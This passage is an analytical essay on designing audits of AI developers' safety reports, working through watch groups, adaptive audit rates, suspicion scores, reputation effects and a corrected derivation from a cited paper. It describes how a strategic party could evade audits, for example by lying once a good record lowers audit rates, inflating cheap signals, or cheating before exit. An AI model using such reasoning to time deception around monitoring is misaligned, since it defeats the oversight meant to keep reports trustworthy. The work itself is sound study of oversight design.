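Suppose exposure costs the developer the penalty F at once and a further amount v at every later release. The later loss might be business from customers who no longer trust its reports, or a fast government review that it no longer qualifies for. In today's money, the later losses add up to δv/(1 − δ), the continuation value that the developer forfeits. It therefore reports honestly if

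g ≤ a × d × (F + δv/(1 − δ)).

With δ at 0.9 and v at $10m, the later losses are worth $90m today, so exposure costs $190m in total. The lowest sufficient audit rate is 20 / (0.8 × 190), or about 13%, down from 25%. The auditor can cut almost half its audits without raising the fine.

The developer must have something to lose, and a government can deliberately provide it. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* models a government that lets private tax auditors earn excess profits and threatens to revoke the licence of any auditor who helps a client evade tax. The threat keeps taxpayers honest even at a low audit rate, but someone has to pay for the excess profits.

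Once a developer has lost v for good, a second exposure costs it only F, and the auditor has to go back to checking 25% of its reports. So even in this simple case the best audit rate depends on the developer's record. It also depends on how much future the developer has left:

| Situation | Later losses, in today's money | Lowest sufficient audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Releases continue indefinitely | $90m | 13% |
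| Five more releases after this one | $37m | 18% |
| One more release after this one | $9m | 23% |
| Last release | $0 | 25% |
| Customers carry out the threat half the time | $45m | 17% |
| Releases continue, but the lie is worth $160m | $90m | 105%, which is impossible |

A developer that is about to close or sell itself has little reason to protect its record. If the audit rate is 13%, misreporting on its last release gains it $20m against an expected loss of $10.5m. The auditor can raise the rate as a closure or sale approaches, but only if it knows that one is coming, and a company in trouble has good reasons to hide it.

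A race can do more damage, because the gain from a false "safe" report may be many times larger than usual if the first company to release a certain kind of model will take most of the market. Even if the auditor checks every report, it can deter only lies worth up to $152m (0.8 × $190m). The later losses may also shrink, because the winner's customers will have no alternative and the loser may have no later releases.

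The condition also fails when customers can't do without a developer's models. Hospitals and government agencies that depend on the models, for example, may keep buying them after the developer's misreporting is exposed, and the developer will know this in advance. An auditor can't make customers leave, but it can threaten to audit the developer more often and can carry out that threat by itself.

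### A watch group for developers with a bad record

The idea of using past findings to set the present audit rate comes from work on tax. *Incentive Generating State Dependent Penalty System* (Landsberger and Meilijson, 1982) describes a scheme in which a taxpayer's treatment depends on their "state", which reflects past behaviour. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) uses a similar scheme to explain why American firms often complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and the expected fines were lower than the cost of complying.

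In Harrington's model, a regulator divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the normal group. When it catches a firm in violation, it moves the firm to a watch group with more inspections and higher fines. A firm that passes an inspection there has a chance of returning to the normal group.

In the running example, suppose the law caps the penalty at $15m. The developer's expected loss from lying is then only $12m even if an audit is certain, so no fixed audit rate deters a lie worth $20m. Suppose also that the developer gets an "unsafe" result every period. The auditor checks 25% of reports from the normal group and every report from the watch group. After a clean audit in the watch group, it returns the developer to the normal group with probability 0.5.

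In the normal group, a lie earns $20m and brings an expected penalty of $3m, for a net gain of $17m. The auditor exposes it with probability 0.2 (0.25 × 0.8). If the developer lies in the normal group and is honest in the watch group, the values of being in each group, N and W, satisfy

N = 17 + 0.9 × (0.8N + 0.2W)

W = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5N + 0.5W).

The solution is about $128m for N and $105m for W, so getting back to the normal group is worth about $23m.

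A developer that lies in the watch group gains $8m at once (20 − 12). But its chance of release is only 10%, compared with 50% for an honest developer, because the audit must first miss the lie. Losing 40 percentage points of the chance at a $23m prize, one period later, costs about $8.4m. The developer is therefore $0.4m better off being honest, even though no fine covers the gain from lying. Economists call this effect *enforcement leverage*.

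The developer still misreports whenever it is in the normal group. Each period, it has a 20% chance of moving to the watch group if it is in the normal group, and a 50% chance of moving back if it is in the watch group. In the long run, it therefore spends 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, of periods in the watch group. The auditor checks about 46% of all reports and gets honest ones 29% of the time, whereas it would get no honest reports if it checked both groups at the same 46% rate.

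### What leverage depends on

The reward for honesty in this scheme is a return to the group where lying pays. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) notes the irony that the "good guys" cheat while the "bad guys" comply. This reward is also weaker when a developer has fewer chances to lie. If only half of its results were unsafe, a return to the normal group would be worth only about $13m. The risk of staying in the watch group would then cost a liar $4.8m, less than the $8m it gains, so the developer would lie in both groups. With these numbers, leverage works only if at least 94% of results are unsafe, which makes it a poor fit for developers whose models usually pass.

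The auditor can fix this by burdening honest developers in the watch group too, for example with slower reviews or a charge for the extra audits. A cost of about $6m per release would restore honesty in the watch group when half the results are unsafe. A cost of about $52m would make the developer honest in the normal group as well. This cost is in effect a larger penalty, so it helps only if the cap on fines doesn't cover it.

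Developers might also refuse to take part. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* studies a setting where firms can stay out of a regulated activity and regulators reward a strong record of compliance. There, the largest possible penalty may not be the best one, and more frequent audits may lower the cost of enforcement. Where audits are voluntary, a $52m watch group would give developers a strong reason to decline them.

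Leverage also depends on the size of the gain. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derived two thresholds that separate firms that always comply, firms that comply only in the watch group and firms that never comply. In the example above, a developer is always honest if its gain is at most $3m and never honest if its gain exceeds about $20.8m, so the scheme would have no effect on a developer with a gain of $21m instead of $20m. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted: A Reconsideration Under Asymmetric Information*, objected more generally that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their costs, and need not hold without those assumptions. An auditor that can tell developers apart might concentrate on those with the most to gain. Garvie and Keeler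 (1994) found that in most circumstances regulators would spend more on firms for which cutting pollution is expensive.

If 5% of audits wrongly accuse an honest developer, as in the running example, honesty in the watch group becomes slightly less attractive than lying. The auditor can fix this by raising the chance of release after a clean audit from 50% to 60%. This strengthens the incentive to be honest in the watch group, but the developer then spends only 26% of its time there, so fewer of its reports are honest. The developer must also be patient enough. Without false alarms, it is honest in the watch group only if δ is at least about 0.87.

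Friesen found that moving firms into the watch group at random takes fewer inspections than moving them there for a bad record. Under the random scheme, the regulator inspects only firms in the watch group, and a firm leaves the group only by passing an inspection. In the running example, the auditor could move developers to the watch group with probability 0.4 and release them after one clean audit. It would still get honest reports 29% of the time, but would check only 29% of reports instead of 46%.

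This amounts to announcing which reports it will check, which is usually a mistake. It works here because the penalty is too small for surprise audits to deter anyone, and the only remaining incentive is the chance to leave the watch group. But an auditor of safety reports could not reasonably announce that it will ignore the other 71%. Friesen also showed that targeting has no advantage if the goal is full compliance, because a firm that always complies has nothing to fear from the watch group. That conclusion assumes that being watched places no burden on an honest firm.

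In the laboratory, leverage exists but is weaker than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University make 61 choices each between complying and violating. In one treatment, complying cost 200 experimental dollars, while the expected fine in the watch group was 150. Students in the watch group who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of release. The theory predicts no compliance in the normal group and full compliance in the watch group, but students complied 11% of the time in the normal group and 63% in the watch group. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. A margin of $0.4m would therefore probably be too small to rely on.

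Regulators use schemes like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some polluters "high priority violators", which makes violations more costly. *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation of High-Dimensional Random Coefficient Models* (2024) draws on a model of that system in which past violations count 10% less each quarter, so they lose about a third of their weight in a year. *Regulatory Dealing: Revisiting the Harrington Paradox* offers an alternative to Harrington's explanation, which is that an agency may tolerate violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. An AI auditor might similarly overlook a flattering chart if the developer is candid about dangerous abilities.

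### Adding a permanent group

Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding Tax Avoidance*, designed a scheme that can make tax evasion as rare as the tax office likes within a fixed budget, provided taxpayers are patient enough. It has a small group with a moderate chance of an audit, a large group with a low chance, and a permanent group that the office always audits. Taxpayers in the small group cheat until an audit catches them and moves them to the large group. There they are honest, since being caught again would put them in the permanent group, so in theory that group stays empty. An audit that finds no cheating returns them to the small group, but audits are so rare that most taxpayers stay in the large group for a long time.

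Suppose the penalty in the running example is $30m, and the auditor checks 50% of reports from the small group and 5% from the large one. The developer would be honest 89% of the time, and the auditor would check only 10% of its reports. A single fixed rate would have to be 83% to deter every lie. But the developer is honest in the large group only if δ is at least about 0.998. At that δ, a loss 300 releases away still counts for more than half its value, and no AI developer is likely to plan that far ahead.

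Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the permanent group, and the regulator has to inspect everyone.

### Auditing according to what is left to lose

An auditor can also adjust the rate continuously instead of sorting participants into groups. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives a resource to one of K participants in each of T rounds, as a non-profit organisation might when sharing out computing time. Each participant privately knows how much it would benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner gives the resource to whoever reports the highest benefit. The planner can't charge money or take the resource back. It can only audit the winner afterwards and, if the winner exaggerated, exclude it from all later rounds.

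A lie gains the winner at most 1. If the winner expects future benefits worth V, an audit with probability p gives a liar an expected loss of p × V, so an audit rate of 1/V is enough to deter lying. This is the repeated-game honesty condition when there is no fine and audits are perfect. For example, a participant that expects an average benefit of 0.2 per round has V = 20 when 100 rounds remain, so the planner audits it 5% of the time. The rate rises to 50% with 10 rounds left and 100% with 5 rounds left. With fewer than 5 rounds left, even a certain audit is not enough to deter a lie.

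High audit rates near the end add little to the total number of audits, because the sum over all rounds of 1 divided by the number of rounds left grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. With five participants that each benefit by at least 0.5 when they win, a planner that knew everyone's expected benefits would need roughly 75 audits in 1,000 rounds and 98 in 10,000.

In practice, the planner doesn't know these benefits. The full mechanism, called AdaAudit, estimates them from how often each participant wins, and audits every win until it has an estimate. Because participants could lie to distort the estimates, anyone can flag an estimate as wrong. If it is too high, the winner faces too few audits and can cheat its rivals, so the rivals flag it. If it is too low, the winner faces too many audits, so the winner flags it.

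Dai and colleagues proved that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the expected number of audits is at most a constant times K³ × log(T) / c, where c here is the minimum benefit of a winner. The total benefit falls short of the ideal by at most K², however many rounds there are. With a fixed audit rate p, the number of audits grows in proportion to T, and the shortfall is at most K(K − 1)/p.

The formula is much less useful for a handful of developers with a few releases a year. AdaAudit sets the audit rate at

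4(1 + K²) / (rounds left × estimated share of wins × c),

or at 100% if that is lower. With five developers that each win a fifth of the time, and c at 0.5, the rate stays at 100% unless more than 1,040 rounds remain. The idealised rule of 1/V carries over better, since an auditor can raise its rate when a developer has less to lose even if it can only guess the amount.

Some of the assumptions also suit computing time better than safety. One is that the planner can commit to its audit policy, and another is that the benefits in each round don't depend on earlier rounds. AdaAudit allows a few lies near the end because each participant is excluded at most once and each lie does limited harm, but one last false report about a dangerous model could do more harm than all the others.

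Dai and colleagues extended the result to audits that a winner can distort by up to a fixed amount. Everyone exaggerates by that amount, so the ranking is unchanged and the resource still goes to the right participant. But a safety report usually has to meet an absolute standard, so unsafe models can pass if every developer exaggerates by the same amount.

### Suspicion scores

An auditor can also raise its rate before it has caught anyone. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents a way to do this for companies that run language models for others. Each provider deposits a stake and promises to use a particular model, but could save money by secretly running a cheaper one. The system reruns a random selection of queries and confiscates part of the stake if it detects a substitution.

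Designers usually check only that the expected confiscation is at least as large as the saving from one round of cheating. Shang and colleagues showed that this is not enough when the system takes a percentage of the remaining stake. With a 20% rate, a provider with a $100 stake loses $20 the first time it is caught, $16 the second and $12.80 the third, but saves the same amount each time it cheats, so a penalty that is just large enough at first becomes too small after one detection.

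If k is the share of the stake confiscated, the expected penalty at the start must be at least 1 + δak/(1 − δ) times the saving. With δ at 0.95, an audit rate a of 1% and k at 20%, the penalty must exceed the saving by at least 3.8%. This margin grows without limit as δ approaches 1, because a more patient provider has longer to profit from the weakened penalty, although patience usually favours honesty. Confiscating the whole stake removes the need for this margin, but it ruins any honest provider that the auditor wrongly accuses.

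To keep the incentive from fading, the system gives every provider a suspicion score that starts at zero. After each round it updates the score from a warning signal between 0 and 1:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × signal

audit rate = base rate + β × score, up to 100%.

The signal combines unusual outputs, changes in workload or response time, and disagreement with other providers. One set of suggested values is λ = 0.02, β = 0.5 and a base rate of 1%. With these values, if a provider cheats constantly and its signal averages 0.45, its audit rate rises to about 12% after 35 rounds and approaches 23.5% in the long run. If the provider then becomes honest and the signal falls to zero, its score halves about every 35 rounds.

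The system also confiscates a larger share of the stake when dishonesty is more likely given the provider's record. After a provider says it is leaving, the system keeps the stake at risk for some time, 200 rounds in the suggested values, and releases it gradually. This delay helps with the problem of exit, and an AI auditor could similarly hold a developer's deposit for a year after its last model release.

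In one calculation, the score cut the base audit rate needed to deter cheating from 37% to 14.5%. But in simulations with deliberately weak penalties, a provider that cheated and then left still earned 9.3% more than an honest one, compared with 13.5% more under a simpler scheme. With penalties closer to those in use, cheating and then leaving lost money on average, although steady cheating still earned about 3%. The mathematical guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate above some minimum. Shang and colleagues leave open whether it holds for a provider that varies its behaviour to keep its score low.

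Their values of δ, 0.92 to 0.98 per day, also look too low. Their estimates of how often providers leave and what locked-up capital costs imply about 0.985 to 0.995. The higher values make the problem with percentage penalties worse than they report, but they also make their own design easier to justify, since it works better with patient providers.

For safety reports, the signal might reflect gaps between published scores and independent tests, unexplained changes in test settings, or complaints from staff. It has to change when a developer falsifies a report, or the audit rate will stay at its base level. Shang and colleagues found that their signal rose with the rate of cheating in models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but nobody has measured an equivalent for safety reports.

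The score would also have to halve sooner. At four releases a year, 35 rounds would take almost nine years. Halving the score in two releases would require a λ of about 0.29, but a single odd reading would then change the audit rate much more.

### Exclusion or probation

AdaAudit excludes a liar for good, while Harrington's watch group lets it earn its way back. In the running example, with the $100m penalty, a 5% false-alarm rate and v at $10m, the auditor could take v away for a few releases or forever:

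| How long the developer loses v | Later losses, in today's money | Lowest sufficient audit rate | Chance of a false accusation in 50 honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 releases | $24m | 21% | 42% |
| 10 releases | $59m | 17% | 34% |
| Permanently | $90m | 14% | 30% |

Permanent exclusion needs the fewest audits and so produces the fewest false accusations. The expected cost to an honest developer is about $1.3m per report in every row, because each accusation costs more in the rows where accusations are rarer. But permanent exclusion concentrates that cost on a few wrongly accused developers, and their punishment never expires.

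Exclusion also works only if the developer values what it loses. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025), an exposed violation ends the relationship, and a firm gains only the chance to violate later by complying. If the firm expects few enough audits, it does better by violating now, even though exposure would end all future gains. A firm that goes unaudited for long may come to expect few audits because it starts to doubt that the inspector has the capacity to audit.

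The weakness of probation is that a developer can behave well until it ends and then misreport again. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment by Alm and colleagues, in which people caught cheating were audited for either future or past years. Audits of future years produced less compliance than audits of past years, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods, but they couldn't change their earlier reports. An AI auditor can re-examine old reports if the developer has to keep its models and test logs, whereas a pollution inspector can't measure past emissions.

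Probation also deters least just after it begins, because a second exposure then adds little to the punishment. If each exposure restarts a three-release probation and there are no false alarms, the auditor in the running example has to check about 23% of reports at the first release of the probation and 20% at the last.

For frontier AI, probation is usually a more believable threat than permanent exclusion, because there are few developers and their customers depend on them. An auditor that wants to keep permanent exclusion for the worst cases should at least confirm the finding with a second, independent audit. That would raise the required audit rate from 14% to about 17%, but cut an honest developer's chance of wrongful exclusion over 50 reports from 30% to about 2%.

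## What the auditor learns about each developer, and how that affects honesty

The auditor can't see whether a developer is strategic or always honest, but each audit gives it some evidence.

Suppose the auditor starts by giving the fictional developer a 50% chance of being the always-honest kind. An honest developer repairs every unsafe model before reporting, so both kinds always report "safe", but 40% of a strategic developer's reports are false. Leaving false alarms aside for now, an audit of an honest developer always comes back clean. An audit of a strategic developer comes back clean with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the developer's reputation after one clean audit:

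0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68) ≈ 0.60.

Each clean audit multiplies the odds that the developer is honest by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Five clean audits therefore turn even odds into about 6.9 to 1, which is a reputation of 0.87. At an audit rate of 25%, five audits take about 20 releases. The auditor learns nothing from the other 15, because either kind of developer would have submitted the same unaudited "safe" report.

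The auditor can learn about a developer's honesty without an audit if honest developers sometimes publish an "unsafe" result instead of repairing the model. If they did so twice as often as strategic ones, each admission would double the odds that the developer is honest, nearly as much evidence as two clean audits provide. Each "safe" report would then slightly lower those odds.

How quickly clean audits raise a developer's reputation depends heavily on how often a strategic developer lies. If only 5% of a strategic developer's reports are false, five clean audits raise a developer's reputation from 0.50 to just 0.55, and reaching 0.87 takes about 47 clean audits, or 190 releases. A strategic developer that stays honest while it builds its record produces the same audit results as an honest one. An auditor that assumes strategic developers lie in 40% of reports will then mistake those results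 for strong evidence of honesty.

Shang and colleagues, who use a similar update for companies that run language models, handle this by choosing the lowest rate of cheating they want to deter and calculating every provider's reputation as if dishonest providers cheated only that often. With an assumed rate of 10%, five clean audits in the running example would raise a developer's reputation to 0.60, the same as one clean audit with an assumed rate of 40%. This makes the auditor harder to fool, but honest developers wait longer for recognition. Shang and colleagues also start every new provider under some suspicion, so that a provider caught cheating gains less by re-registering under a new name.

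False alarms barely change the value of a clean audit, but they make an accusation less conclusive. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor accuses an honest developer in 5% of audits and a strategic one in 35%. An accusation therefore divides the odds that the developer is honest by seven, which cancels the effect of about five clean audits.

### A good record as an asset and as a licence

A good record gives a strategic developer a reason to stay honest, because the record is valuable and being caught lying would destroy it. But if the auditor checks trusted developers less often, a good record also makes lying more tempting, because a later lie is less likely to be exposed.

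Suppose the auditor sets the audit rate at half the probability that the developer is strategic, so a developer with a reputation of 0.50 faces a 25% rate. Suppose also that exposure costs the developer the $100m penalty plus the value of its record, which is $90m times its reputation. The table compares the rate under this rule with the lowest rate that would deter a lie worth $20m to the developer.

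| Clean audits so far | Reputation | Audit rate under the rule | Lowest sufficient audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 16% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 12% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1% | 13% |

Lying becomes profitable after the third clean audit, when the expected profit from a lie is about $4m, and this rises to about $11m after the fifth. The developer gives up nothing to build its clean record, because honesty was its best choice under the earlier, higher audit rates. Passing three audits takes about 15 releases, so the auditor would see several years of honest reports before the first false one.

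Reducing audits as a reputation grows, or *tapering*, is safe as long as the audit rate stays above the rate in the last column. Within that limit, the auditor can cut its audits of the most trusted developer by about a quarter. It can cut further only if the record is worth more to the developer. It has to stop cutting, or audit more, when the developer has few releases left or could gain unusually large benefits from one lie, because that is when a strategic developer would risk its record by lying. For example, deterring a lie worth $60m requires an audit rate of 39% when the developer has a full $90m record at stake.

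*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) is a paper on AI agents that have to justify their claims to a validator. It suggests, as future work, that the validator could let its audit probability fall towards zero as an agent's reputation grows, and rely on reputation for deterrence. Reputation can't deter by itself, because an agent that expects no audits doesn't expect to lose its reputation. In the running example, an audit rate of 1% would be enough to deter misreporting only if exposure cost the developer $2.5bn.

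*TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised AI services, scores each human auditor by a moving average of how often their votes match the consensus. A higher score lowers the probability that a wrong vote is penalised, but never below a fixed minimum, to prevent complacency. A minimum audit rate would prevent complacency among developers in the same way.

An auditor that can't commit to an audit policy in advance won't keep to a minimum audit rate. In the inspection game, a $2m audit was worth its cost only if at least 10% of "safe" reports were false. Once a developer's reputation exceeds 0.90, the chance that its report is false is below 10% even if strategic developers always lie. The auditor then stops auditing that developer, which can lie without risk if it is strategic.

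Simulations suggest that trust can survive some exploitation if relationships last long enough. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) simulated strategies competing in repeated games where checking on the other player lowers a player's payoff. One strategy trusts a partner after enough cooperation, and another cooperates until its partner trusts it and then defects. With about 20 rounds per relationship, the trusting strategy did well when the stakes were moderate. When the stakes were high, it remained the most common strategy only in longer relationships. If each release counts as one round, an AI developer with four releases a year would need five years to complete even 20 rounds with its auditor.

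### When developers also judge the auditor

Developers also learn about their auditor. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a relationship in which each side has a reputation. The "sender" (here, the developer) either tells the truth or deceives for a gain of B, and the "receiver" (here, the auditor) either trusts the report or pays to check it. Both see whether the auditor checks, a check always reveals the truth, and an exposed deception ends the relationship. The developer may be a type that is always honest, and the auditor may be a "vigilant" type that always checks.

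Two beliefs therefore summarise the history: the auditor's belief that the developer is honest, and the developer's belief that the auditor is vigilant. A vigilant auditor checks every report. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor is vigilant, and that an ordinary auditor checks 25% of reports. It then expects a check with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5%. If the auditor checks, the developer raises its estimate of the chance that the auditor is vigilant to 0.1/0.325, or 31%. If the auditor skips even one check, the estimate drops to zero.

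Lukyanov argues that each side follows a cutoff: the auditor checks when its belief in the developer's honesty is low enough, and the developer deceives when its belief in the auditor's vigilance is low enough. If so, audits should become less frequent as the developer's reputation grows, and terminations should cluster after bursts of auditing. The clustering is largely a result of checking more reports. In the running example, with a reputation of 0.50 and an audit rate of 25%, 4% of reports lead to exposure. If the auditor doubles its rate for a year, exposures also double at first, even though developers are no less honest than before. A cluster of exposures after a burst of auditing is therefore weak evidence that developers' behaviour has become worse.

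#### Correcting the developer's condition

The condition that makes the developer indifferent between lying and honesty contains an error in the paper. Let p be the probability of a check, C the developer's continuation value after a clean check, and T its continuation value after a period without a check. Lukyanov's equation for the developer's value (4.1) gives these payoffs:

Deceiving: B + δ(1 − p)T

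Telling the truth: δ(1 − p)T + δpC

If no check takes place, the developer continues with T whether it lied or not, so that term cancels. The developer is indifferent when

B = δpC.

Condition (5.1) is printed as B = δp(C − T), but subtracting T does not follow from equation 4.1. The corrected condition agrees with the honesty condition for repeated audits when there is no fine and every audit is accurate. It also agrees with the paper's later equation for punishments of limited length if the developer expects nothing after exposure.

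The correction affects several conclusions:

- **The required rate of checks.** Lukyanov derives a rate of (1 − δ)/δ, or 11% with δ at 0.9. The derivation uses B/(1 − δ), the value of deceiving in every period without ever being caught, for the difference C − T. No developer can expect C to be larger than that, so under the corrected condition 11% is a minimum. If C is half as large, the auditor has to check 22% of reports. The printed condition can't hold at all in this special case, because the paper sets T at the same maximum.
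- **Probation instead of termination.** The paper finds that a punishment of limited length can produce the same cutoffs as ending the relationship. Its proof treats termination as equivalent to a punishment of length zero. Under the corrected condition, termination is equivalent to a punishment that never ends. If a developer returns to its old position after ten periods of probation, the auditor needs about 54% more checks to deter it, with δ at 0.9.
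- **Patience.** The minimum rate still falls as the developer becomes more patient, but this alone doesn't establish how the equilibrium rate changes, since C may change too.

The paper's argument for tapering also has inconsistent signs. In one proposition, the net cost of a check falls as the developer's reputation rises, and the paper concludes that the auditor checks less, although a lower cost would make it check more. The paper also states in one place that a higher cost of checking raises the auditor's cutoff, and in another that it lowers the cutoff. Tapering is still plausible because an audit of a trusted developer is less likely to find anything, but this paper is weak support for it.

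#### When silence suggests weakness

Even a good auditor leaves most reports unchecked, so it is unrealistic for one skipped check to destroy an auditor's reputation. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov lets the developer learn more gradually. The auditor may be fully functioning, in which case more effort produces more audits, or it may lack the capacity to audit often. A missed audit changes only the developer's belief about the auditor, while a clean audit suggests both that the auditor can do its job and that the developer complies.

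Suppose a functioning auditor in the running example checks 30% of reports and a constrained one checks 5%. The developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its auditor is constrained, so it expects an audit rate of 27.5%, which is enough to deter it from lying. Each release without an audit multiplies the odds that the auditor is constrained by 0.95/0.70. After three such releases, the developer puts the chance at 22% and expects an audit rate of 24.6%, which is below the 25% needed to deter a lie when only the penalty is at stake. A functioning auditor leaves three reports in a row unchecked 34% of the time, so a developer could easily come to expect too few audits to deter it even though its auditor still checks 30% of reports.

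Lukyanov proves that a long enough silence makes every strategic firm break the rules, even though a functioning inspector is making its greatest effort. In this "capacity trap", further silence makes the firm expect still fewer audits. The proof assumes that a constrained inspector audits less often than a functioning one does even at low effort.

The theorem is better evidence that the trap can exist than that it is common. In Lukyanov's numerical example, 61 consecutive missed audits guarantee the trap when δ is 0.5, 575 when δ is 0.9, and 9,892 when δ is 0.99. Firms may start breaking the rules much earlier, but the proof can't establish how often. When δ is 0.9, it guarantees only that the probability of 575 consecutive missed audits is at least about 5 in a million.

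A clean audit can offer a way out of the trap. In the running example, it divides the odds that the firm is the constrained kind by six, which lowers the probability from 22% to about 4%. But it also improves the firm's reputation, which gives the inspector less reason to keep looking, so Lukyanov can't guarantee that the firm will then comply.

The auditor can also slow the fall in a developer's expected audit rate after unaudited releases by raising the rate it can maintain when constrained. Suppose it shares staff with another organisation, which lets it check 10% of reports even when constrained but slightly lowers its full-strength rate to 29.4%. The developer initially expects the same 27.5% as before, but that expectation now falls below 25% after five unaudited releases instead of three. Publishing the total number of audits across all developers would help too, because each developer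 could then tell whether it had gone unaudited by chance or because the auditor lacked capacity.

A long relationship without any findings is ambiguous for the same reason. Lukyanov shows that within the trap, the strategic firms that survive are increasingly those with constrained inspectors, because functioning inspectors catch and remove more of the strategic firms they inspect.

### Why a reputation for honesty may fade

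When audits can produce false alarms, an excellent reputation partly protects a developer from bad audit results. If the auditor is 99% sure that a developer is honest, one accusation lowers that only to 93%, because the auditor thinks the accusation is probably a false alarm. A strategic developer with such a reputation risks little by lying, so it lies more often. It is then accused more often than an honest developer would be, and the auditor gradually notices the difference.

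Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when others observe a player's behaviour imperfectly, the player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type. Their follow-up on private reputations, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), describes the earlier setting as an informed player facing short-lived, uninformed opponents. Customers who each buy once from a long-lived developer would be an example of such opponents.

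The theorem rules out permanent deception, but a long deception is still possible. In the running example, a developer that starts with a reputation of 0.99 and then falsifies 40% of its reports falls to 0.50 after about 11 audits on average. At an audit rate of 25%, that takes about 42 releases, and it takes longer if the auditor has tapered. The theorem also has an exception that favours steady auditing. If the audit rate is high enough to make honesty worthwhile, honest reporting is an equilibrium even for a developer that everyone knows to be strategic. The developer's good reputation then doesn't have to fade, because it has no reason to misreport.

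### Good results that a developer can manufacture

An auditor may want to judge developers by evidence that costs less than an audit, such as published scores or the apparent quality of their safety work. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2021) examined the risk of doing this in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, using a model of an investor and a startup. Only the startup knows whether it is worth funding. The investor watches a noisy measure of the startup's performance and occasionally gets a chance to withdraw. A bad startup can secretly pay to make its measured performance look like a good startup's.

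If the startup is patient enough, it inflates its performance most when its reputation is at the point where the investor would withdraw. Expected performance therefore peaks just before the investor withdraws. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies such as Theranos and Luckin Coffee reported impressive results shortly before investors pulled out. Likewise, an auditor should not be much reassured by unusually strong scores from a developer it already suspects.

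More precise measurement doesn't necessarily help the investor, because the more precise the measure, the more closely a bad startup has to imitate a good one to avoid discovery. If the bad startup closes 90% of the gap in average performance, the investor needs about 100 times as much data to tell the two kinds apart. When the investor can act quickly, an extremely precise measure gives it no useful information. Precision does help if chances to withdraw are rare, since the startup then has less reason to pretend. The investor also learns nothing useful when both sides are extremely patient.

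This result is worse for investors than for auditors. The investor in the model gains nothing from inflated performance, whereas an auditor benefits if a strategic developer imitates an honest one by reporting honestly. The auditor does not learn the developer's character, but the public gets true reports while the imitation lasts. The danger comes from evidence that a dishonest developer can produce without reporting honestly, such as polished documentation or prompt answers to questions. A reputation is therefore more informative when it is based on comparisons between reports and the underlying test records.

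### Auditing in order to keep learning

A developer's incentives can change after it has earned a good record. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a world that switches between a high-risk state, where people have opportunities to break the rules, and a low-risk state, where they have none. The monitor can't see the state, but if it catches someone, it knows that the risk is high. It becomes less suspicious when it looks and finds nothing, and its suspicion drifts back to the long-run average when it stops looking.

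Suppose a developer has either nothing or much to gain by lying, with a 10% chance of switching between the two at each release. After a run of clean audits, the auditor estimates only a 5% chance that the developer has much to gain. Even if nothing suspicious happens, that estimate rises to 35% after five unaudited releases and approaches 50% if the auditor never returns.

Che and colleagues compare three ways to monitor. A *static* monitor ignores past detections. A *myopic* monitor uses them to predict today's risk and checks only when the expected benefit today exceeds the cost. An *optimal* monitor also counts the value of what it will learn.

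The myopic monitor does no better than the static one in the long run, even though it uses more information. It gathers data only while monitoring already seems worthwhile, and it eases off once its suspicion falls to the point where monitoring and not monitoring are equally good, so the data never let it do strictly better than always monitoring. Che and colleagues mention New York City's use of data to find illegally divided homes, which raised the share of inspections that ended in a vacate order from 13% to more than 70%. Their result is a reason not to judge such programmes by hit rates alone, which don't cover buildings that nobody inspects.

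The optimal monitor keeps looking at levels of suspicion where a myopic one would stop. When risk is neither very low nor very high, it settles on partial monitoring that holds its suspicion steady. Each period without a detection lowers suspicion by exactly as much as the chance of a change raises it. In the developer example, let s be the auditor's suspicion. Holding it steady takes an audit rate of

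[0.1(1 − s) − 0.1s] / [s(1 − s) × 0.4 × 0.8],

if a developer with much to gain falsifies 40% of its reports. At a suspicion of 35%, the rate is about 41%. An auditor that checks less often will grow more suspicious even if it finds nothing.

Unlike the auditor in the inspection game, the optimal monitor checks to gain information as well as to catch current violations. This added reason to check means that people break the rules less often in equilibrium and that higher penalties again reduce violations. The value of information therefore partly substitutes for the ability to commit to checking.

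But Che and colleagues also prove that the advantage disappears if the people being monitored see the same data as the monitor, because they can work out how suspicious the monitor is at each moment and adjust. The main model avoids this by assuming a large population in which each person acts rarely and knows nothing of past detections. A frontier developer knows its own audit history, so the benefit for deterrence may be small unless the auditor has information the developer lacks, such as confidential staff complaints or findings at other companies.

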